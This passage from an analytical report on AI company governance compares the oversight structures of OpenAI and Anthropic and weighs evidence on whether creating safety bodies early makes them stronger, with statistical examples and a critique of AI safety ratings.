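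The people who can easily sue are therefore insiders. If the trustees stopped paying attention to safety, the company could sue them, but its managers might welcome less oversight.

| Document or power | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2015 certificate | The nonprofit's board | State attorneys general | Yes, they won concessions in 2025 |
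| OpenAI's 2018 Charter | OpenAI | Nobody | No |
| OpenAI board's right to dismiss the chief executive, before 2025 | The nonprofit's board | The board itself | Yes, staff and investors reversed its decision in 2023 |
| OpenAI's 2025 conditions | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | State attorneys general | Not in a public dispute |
| Anthropic's public benefit purpose | Directors and stockholders | Stockholders with a minimum stake | No known lawsuit |
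| Anthropic's trust | Trustees with others, or founders with employees on Mowshowitz's reading | Trustees, the company, the founders' company and very large stockholders | No known open conflict |
| Anthropic's Class F share | Nobody without the founders' consent | The founders | No, it dates from the 2026 listing |

### The pull toward profit

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, argued after OpenAI's crisis that unusual governance cannot remove the profit motive from a company that depends on investors and highly paid staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, develops this worry, arguing that people a company cannot do without can pull it away from its social aims, regardless of its charter.

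Suppose a trust insists on a delay that lowers the share price by 10 percent. An engineer with $3 million in shares loses $300,000 and can take a job with a competitor. The trustees own no shares, so they are free to insist, but they cannot train a model without her. If enough of her colleagues feel the same, the engineers have the real authority despite the trustees' formal authority. This can happen without greed, because the engineers may honestly believe that their company is the most careful one and should not fall behind.

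But staff do not always favor profit. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition for slower development in 2026, and many of Anthropic's early recruits joined because they feared AI. If such people remain a majority, giving employees a vote could protect the trust. That protection could fail if later recruits come for the pay, or if current staff become so wealthy that a delay looks more expensive than it used to.

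There is also a good case for trying these structures. Anthropic argues that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public has no contract and cannot bargain. The more a company might harm outsiders, the worse it is for its directors to answer only to stockholders. A director whom a trust can reelect has at least one reason to resist a rushed release. Investors also have fair warning, since those who read the prospectus know that profit may have to wait.

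This does not refute Tallarita, because a director with better incentives still needs engineers and money. It suggests that guardians can help in close decisions, when the staff are divided and the company can bear the consequences. They are much less likely to prevail when nearly everyone else in the company opposes them, as happened to the OpenAI board.

### Fixed at founding or renegotiated?

OpenAI's founding terms changed mostly when it needed money. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 because donations were too small, and removed the profit caps in 2025 when investors wanted ordinary shares. Fried told Gioino that the original nonprofit was the only structure OpenAI chose, and that every later one was the best compromise available. The nonprofit kept control, but it might not have without the attorneys general.

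Anthropic had more freedom to design its structure, but it also reopened the terms when it raised money. The first investors' documents provided for the committee. In a 2023 funding round, the company replaced the committee with the trust and gave investors their own board seat, and it added the founders' share when it went public. Only its status as a public benefit corporation has stayed the same. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, roughly as promised, but by then it had to share power with a founders' vote that nobody had announced in 2021 or 2023.

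How badly a company needs money seems to affect these negotiations more than its age does. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing, according to Mowshowitz, so it could offer public investors shares with hardly any influence. DeepMind was in a similarly strong position only while Google was trying to buy it. Both companies' founders could ask for a great deal, and their demands depended on their priorities at the time.

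Federal law protects ELSI's 5 percent and the IRBs' veto, and the institutions concerned cannot amend that law. OpenAI's 2025 conditions come closest to this protection, because the company needs outside consent to loosen them. No comparable outsider protects Anthropic's trust. New Class A shares cannot dilute the founders' vote, so the next large change may come from founders leaving rather than from a funding round. Once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, the founders' share of the vote will no longer stand between the trustees and the investors.

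## Can the effect of timing be separated from its causes?

University IRBs, the Navy's SUBSAFE program and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee were created late and have the power to stop work, while the Clinical Center's committee was created early and could only advise. These bodies also worked under different laws, faced different dangers and had different founders. Any of those differences could have produced the pattern, so it may not count against starting early.

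### Fourteen bodies on three clocks

The scoring sheet gives each item 0 to 2 points. In the table, "authority" is the score for appointment and removal. A body is early on the founding clock if it existed within a year of the organization's founding, on the work clock if it existed within a year of the first capability work, and on the harm clock if it existed before the first recognized harm. Question marks indicate doubtful entries, and dashes indicate missing evidence. Scoring the sheet's items on real authority would require minutes or testimony, which few of these bodies have made public.

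| Safety body | Founding clock | Work clock | Harm clock | Authority | Budget | Veto | External mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Research Committee (1953) | Early | Early? | Early? | 1 | – | 0 | No |
| SUBSAFE (1963) | Late | Late | Late | 1? | – | 2 | No |
| IRB at an old university (1966–1974) | Late | Late | Late? | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| RAC (1974, scored before 1997) | Late | Late | Early | 1? | 1? | 1? | For NIH grantees |
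| NASA headquarters safety office (1986) | Late | Late | Late | 1 | 0? | 0 | No |
| ELSI grants program (1990) | Early | Early | Early | 0? | 2 | 0 | For its budget only |
| DeepMind ethics board (2014) | Late | Late | Early | – | – | 2? | No |
| OpenAI's first safety team (2016) | Early | Early | Early | 0? | – | 0? | No |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI (2019) | Late | Late | – | 1? | – | 1 | No |
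| Meta's privacy officers (2019) | Late | Late | Late | 2 | – | – | Yes |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (2020) | Late | Late | – | – | – | 1? | From a funder inside the university |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils (by 2023) | Late | Late | Late | 1? | – | 1? | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2023) | Late | Late | Early? | – | – | 1? | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee (2024) | Late | Late | Late? | 2? | – | 2 | Yes, since 2025 |

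Two of the three bodies that count as early when timing is measured from the organization's founding are borderline cases. The ELSI program paid for research on the genome project's consequences, and OpenAI's first safety team mainly did research, so neither had a known duty to review its organization's projects. DeepMind's ethics board scores two points for a veto over AGI, but those points are doubtful, and the board apparently met only once.

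Late bodies have stronger vetoes on every clock, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the definition of "early".

| Definition of "early" | Average veto score, early bodies | Average veto score, late bodies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work clock, within one year | 0 (3 bodies) | 1.3 (10 bodies) | 1.3 |
| Work clock, within three years | 0.4 (5) | 1.4 (8) | 1.0 |
| Harm clock | 0.7 (6) | 1.4 (5) | 0.7 |
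| Harm clock, if OpenAI's first harm was in July 2026 | 0.9 (7) | 1.3 (4) | 0.4 |

Measuring from founding gives the same averages as the first row. The last two rows differ only in which of OpenAI's accidents counts as its first harm. That choice reclassifies one committee from late to early, which nearly halves the gap.

External mandates also complicate the comparison. The IRB, the RAC and the OpenAI Foundation's committee all draw their powers from a mandate. They average 1.7 points for their vetoes, compared with 0.8 for the other ten scored bodies. All three are late on the work clock, and excluding them lowers the average for late bodies from 1.3 to 1.1.

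Ten of the 14 budget cells are blank. Public records often show who may stop a project but rarely how large a budget those people control, so these cases cannot show whether safety bodies created early are better funded.

### Why the pattern could mislead

A founder who worries about accidents may hire safety staff in the first month and then defend them in every budget dispute. An outsider would see an early body with lasting power and might credit the early start, although the founder was behind both. Suppose ten of 20 laboratories have worried founders. Eight of those ten start their safety bodies early, and so do two of the other ten. Under a worried founder, a body has an 80 percent chance of becoming strong whenever it began, and under any other founder it has a 20 percent chance. The expected number of strong bodies among the ten early ones is

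8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8.

Among the ten late ones, it is 3.2. So early bodies are more than twice as likely to be strong, even though timing has no effect.

Some fields frighten people before anyone gets hurt, and that fear can lead to both an early safety body and strict rules. Scientists asked for the RAC within two years of making the first recombinant molecules, and the same fear helped make them accept NIH's rules. A laboratory that studies bird migration is unlikely to have a safety body as early or as powerful. Researchers who compare different fields may therefore attribute to early timing a strength that comes from the danger of the work.

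Accidents have the opposite effect, because they prompt the creation of late safety bodies and also strengthen them. After the loss of the Thresher, the Navy set up SUBSAFE and took the power to waive safety requirements away from program managers, who would probably have resisted this a year earlier. The effect of delay cannot be separated from the effect of the accident on the harm clock, because a body is late on that clock only if it was created after a harm.

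Failed organizations tend to be forgotten. Few people would know about NASA's reliability office of the early 1960s if investigators had not traced its history after the Columbia accident. A start-up that closed in its second year may have left no public record of its safety staff. Some start-ups may have closed because a strong safety board delayed their product, and others because a weak one let an accident happen. Nobody knows whether their records would strengthen or weaken the case for creating a safety function early.

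Writers also prefer dramatic cases, such as the Thresher, Challenger and the dismissal of Sam Altman. They are unlikely to write a book about a hospital that opened in 1985 with an IRB and has never had a scandal, even though its board was early and has an absolute veto. Adding three such hospitals to the table would raise the average for early bodies on the founding clock from 0 to 1. Adding ten would raise it to about 1.5, and early bodies would then look stronger than late ones.

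### Five of six against two of six

Even a fair sample of about this size would provide little evidence. Suppose a researcher examines 12 bodies and finds that 5 of the 6 early ones are strong (83 percent), but only 2 of the 6 late ones (33 percent). Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if timing and strength were unrelated.

The calculation keeps the totals fixed at six early bodies, six late ones and seven strong ones. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 are strong, and if timing is irrelevant they are all equally likely. The number of ways that put *k* strong bodies in the early group is

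C(6, k) × C(6, 7 − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This gives 90 ways to have five strong early bodies and 6 ways to have six, or 96 in all. Another 96 ways favor the late bodies by as much or more. The two-sided probability, or p, is therefore 192/792, or about 0.24. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide almost one time in four, while researchers conventionally look for a p below 0.05.

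A study this small would usually miss even a large effect, so a p of 0.24 does not show that timing is unimportant. If the true rates were 83 and 33 percent, a study with six bodies in each group would get a p below 0.05 only about 15 percent of the time. If each group had twice as many bodies and the percentages stayed the same (10 of 12 against 4 of 12), p would be about 0.04.

The test also assumes that the bodies are independent, but real ones share rules and people. The same regulations give thousands of IRBs the same veto. Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Counting such bodies separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Whoever decides which bodies are strong should also not know which were early, since someone who expects early bodies to do well may judge them more leniently.

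The 14 bodies in the table are not a random sample of safety functions, since no complete list to draw from seems to exist. A larger sample would reduce the role of chance but would not solve the problem of worried founders. If that example had 2,000 laboratories instead of 20, the p-value would be tiny even though timing still had no effect.

### Studies that could do better

Researchers could follow a single organization through a change of leader or owner. Its field, founding date and original safety rules stay the same, so if the safety body loses power soon after the founder leaves, the founder was probably protecting it. The change should have a cause unrelated to safety, such as illness or a planned retirement. Google's purchase of DeepMind would not qualify, because safety was part of the negotiations.

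Such a study would need several years of records from before and after the change, covering the body's budget and staff, its advice on each project and what managers then decided. If the body got its way in eight of ten disputes under the founder but only three of ten under the successor, that would be good evidence that the founder had personally protected it. It would not show whether timing mattered. For that, the researcher would have to repeat the study in many organizations and check whether bodies created early lost less power than those created late.

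Researchers could also match organizations in the same field, such as gene therapy start-ups of similar size, age and funding that did equally risky work but created their safety bodies at different times. They would need the dates for all three clocks and scores from someone who had not seen those dates. Company registers and grant databases could help them find the firms that failed.

Evidence of what the founders cared about would be the hardest to collect, and their speeches are not enough. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI in March 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company became a benefit corporation that April and quietly gave up this status in May 2024. Early budgets, job advertisements and internal messages would be better evidence. Even with these, matching can balance only the differences that researchers have measured.

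Legal mandates offer a better chance of separating timing from its causes, because a law can force an organization to create a safety body at a time its founders did not choose. Since 1974, federal law has given institutional review boards (IRBs) at new hospitals and old universities the same veto, so any difference between them would have to be in how much authority they have in practice. Researchers could compare how often the boards reduced a study's risks, how many staff they had per 100 proposals, and whether they ever stopped a project that an influential professor wanted.

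The fairest comparison would be between institutions that began research on people shortly before 1974 and those that began shortly after, since a university founded in 1850 differs from a new hospital in much more than the age of its board. Some of the data may already exist in the original records of the University of Michigan's 1970s survey. If those records survive, researchers could add the year each institution created its board.

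Researchers can also learn from rules that apply to some institutions before others. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made NIH's gene-splicing guidelines binding on companies there, while companies in most other places could still ignore them. Suppose safety bodies in Cambridge gained 2 points for real authority over five years and those elsewhere gained 0.5. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the estimated effect of the ordinance would be 1.5 points. Researchers could then check whether the effect was larger for companies that were new when the rule took effect. They would need the date the rule began to apply to each company, and scores from before and after.

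AI companies may soon provide similar data. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Because they all face the same deadline, there will be no similar company without auditors for comparison. But the companies will differ in age, since OpenAI will be 11 years old at the deadline and Anthropic will be five. Researchers would need to record how much power the companies' own safety staff had before the auditors arrived. The draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies, would give researchers more time to do this, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

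### Ratings of AI companies

A powerful safety body may not make anyone safer, so these studies would also need a measure of results. Public ratings are an obvious candidate for AI companies. For the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on six subjects, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where a C is worth 2 points and an A is worth 4. OpenAI received 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, and the other five companies scored below 1.

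A founder's early concern about advanced AI may help a company's score, but it does not guarantee a high one. The founders of the top three companies had all warned about advanced AI, but so had Musk, and xAI received 0.65. The rankings also change too quickly for founding dates to explain them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. This was also the first edition for which xAI did not return the institute's survey.

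The overall grade is a poor measure of results because it partly measures their supposed cause. Two of the six subjects are safety frameworks and governance, and the evidence on frameworks includes whether a company has a dedicated risk executive. A company can therefore get a better grade for having a risk executive, even if that executive achieves nothing.

The grades for current harms avoid most of this overlap. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D−, and xAI an F. But these grades combine test scores with privacy practices, known incidents and military work. The institute considers good test scores a minimum, because standard tests miss many real harms, such as damage to users' mental health.

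The institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. Only five of the nine companies returned its survey, so a careful company that discloses little may look careless. The Index does not cover how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture. The experts stopped receiving new evidence on June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's reorganization and Anthropic's delays. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is larger than ordinary disagreement among the experts.

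None of the 37 indicators records when a company created its safety bodies or what it spends on them, and these are the most serious omissions for research on timing. The survey included a question about how many technical employees worked on safety, but only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number ("10+").

The Index is more useful on formal authority, because the institute summarizes each company's rules. Meta's chief AI officer, for example, approves releases. Google DeepMind's framework does not identify a single body that makes the decision, and xAI's does not specify who makes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) goes into more detail, scoring 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. It includes quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so other researchers can check them. But a company could score well on its framework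 and still ignore it.

The Index also has some evidence on whether early commitments last. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Meta was a late starter and Anthropic was not, but both retreated, so competition may have mattered more than their origins.

Tests of how models behave come closer to measuring results. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worst. That may have more to do with the kind of company that releases such models, or with how much it can spend on training them, than with when it hired its safety staff.
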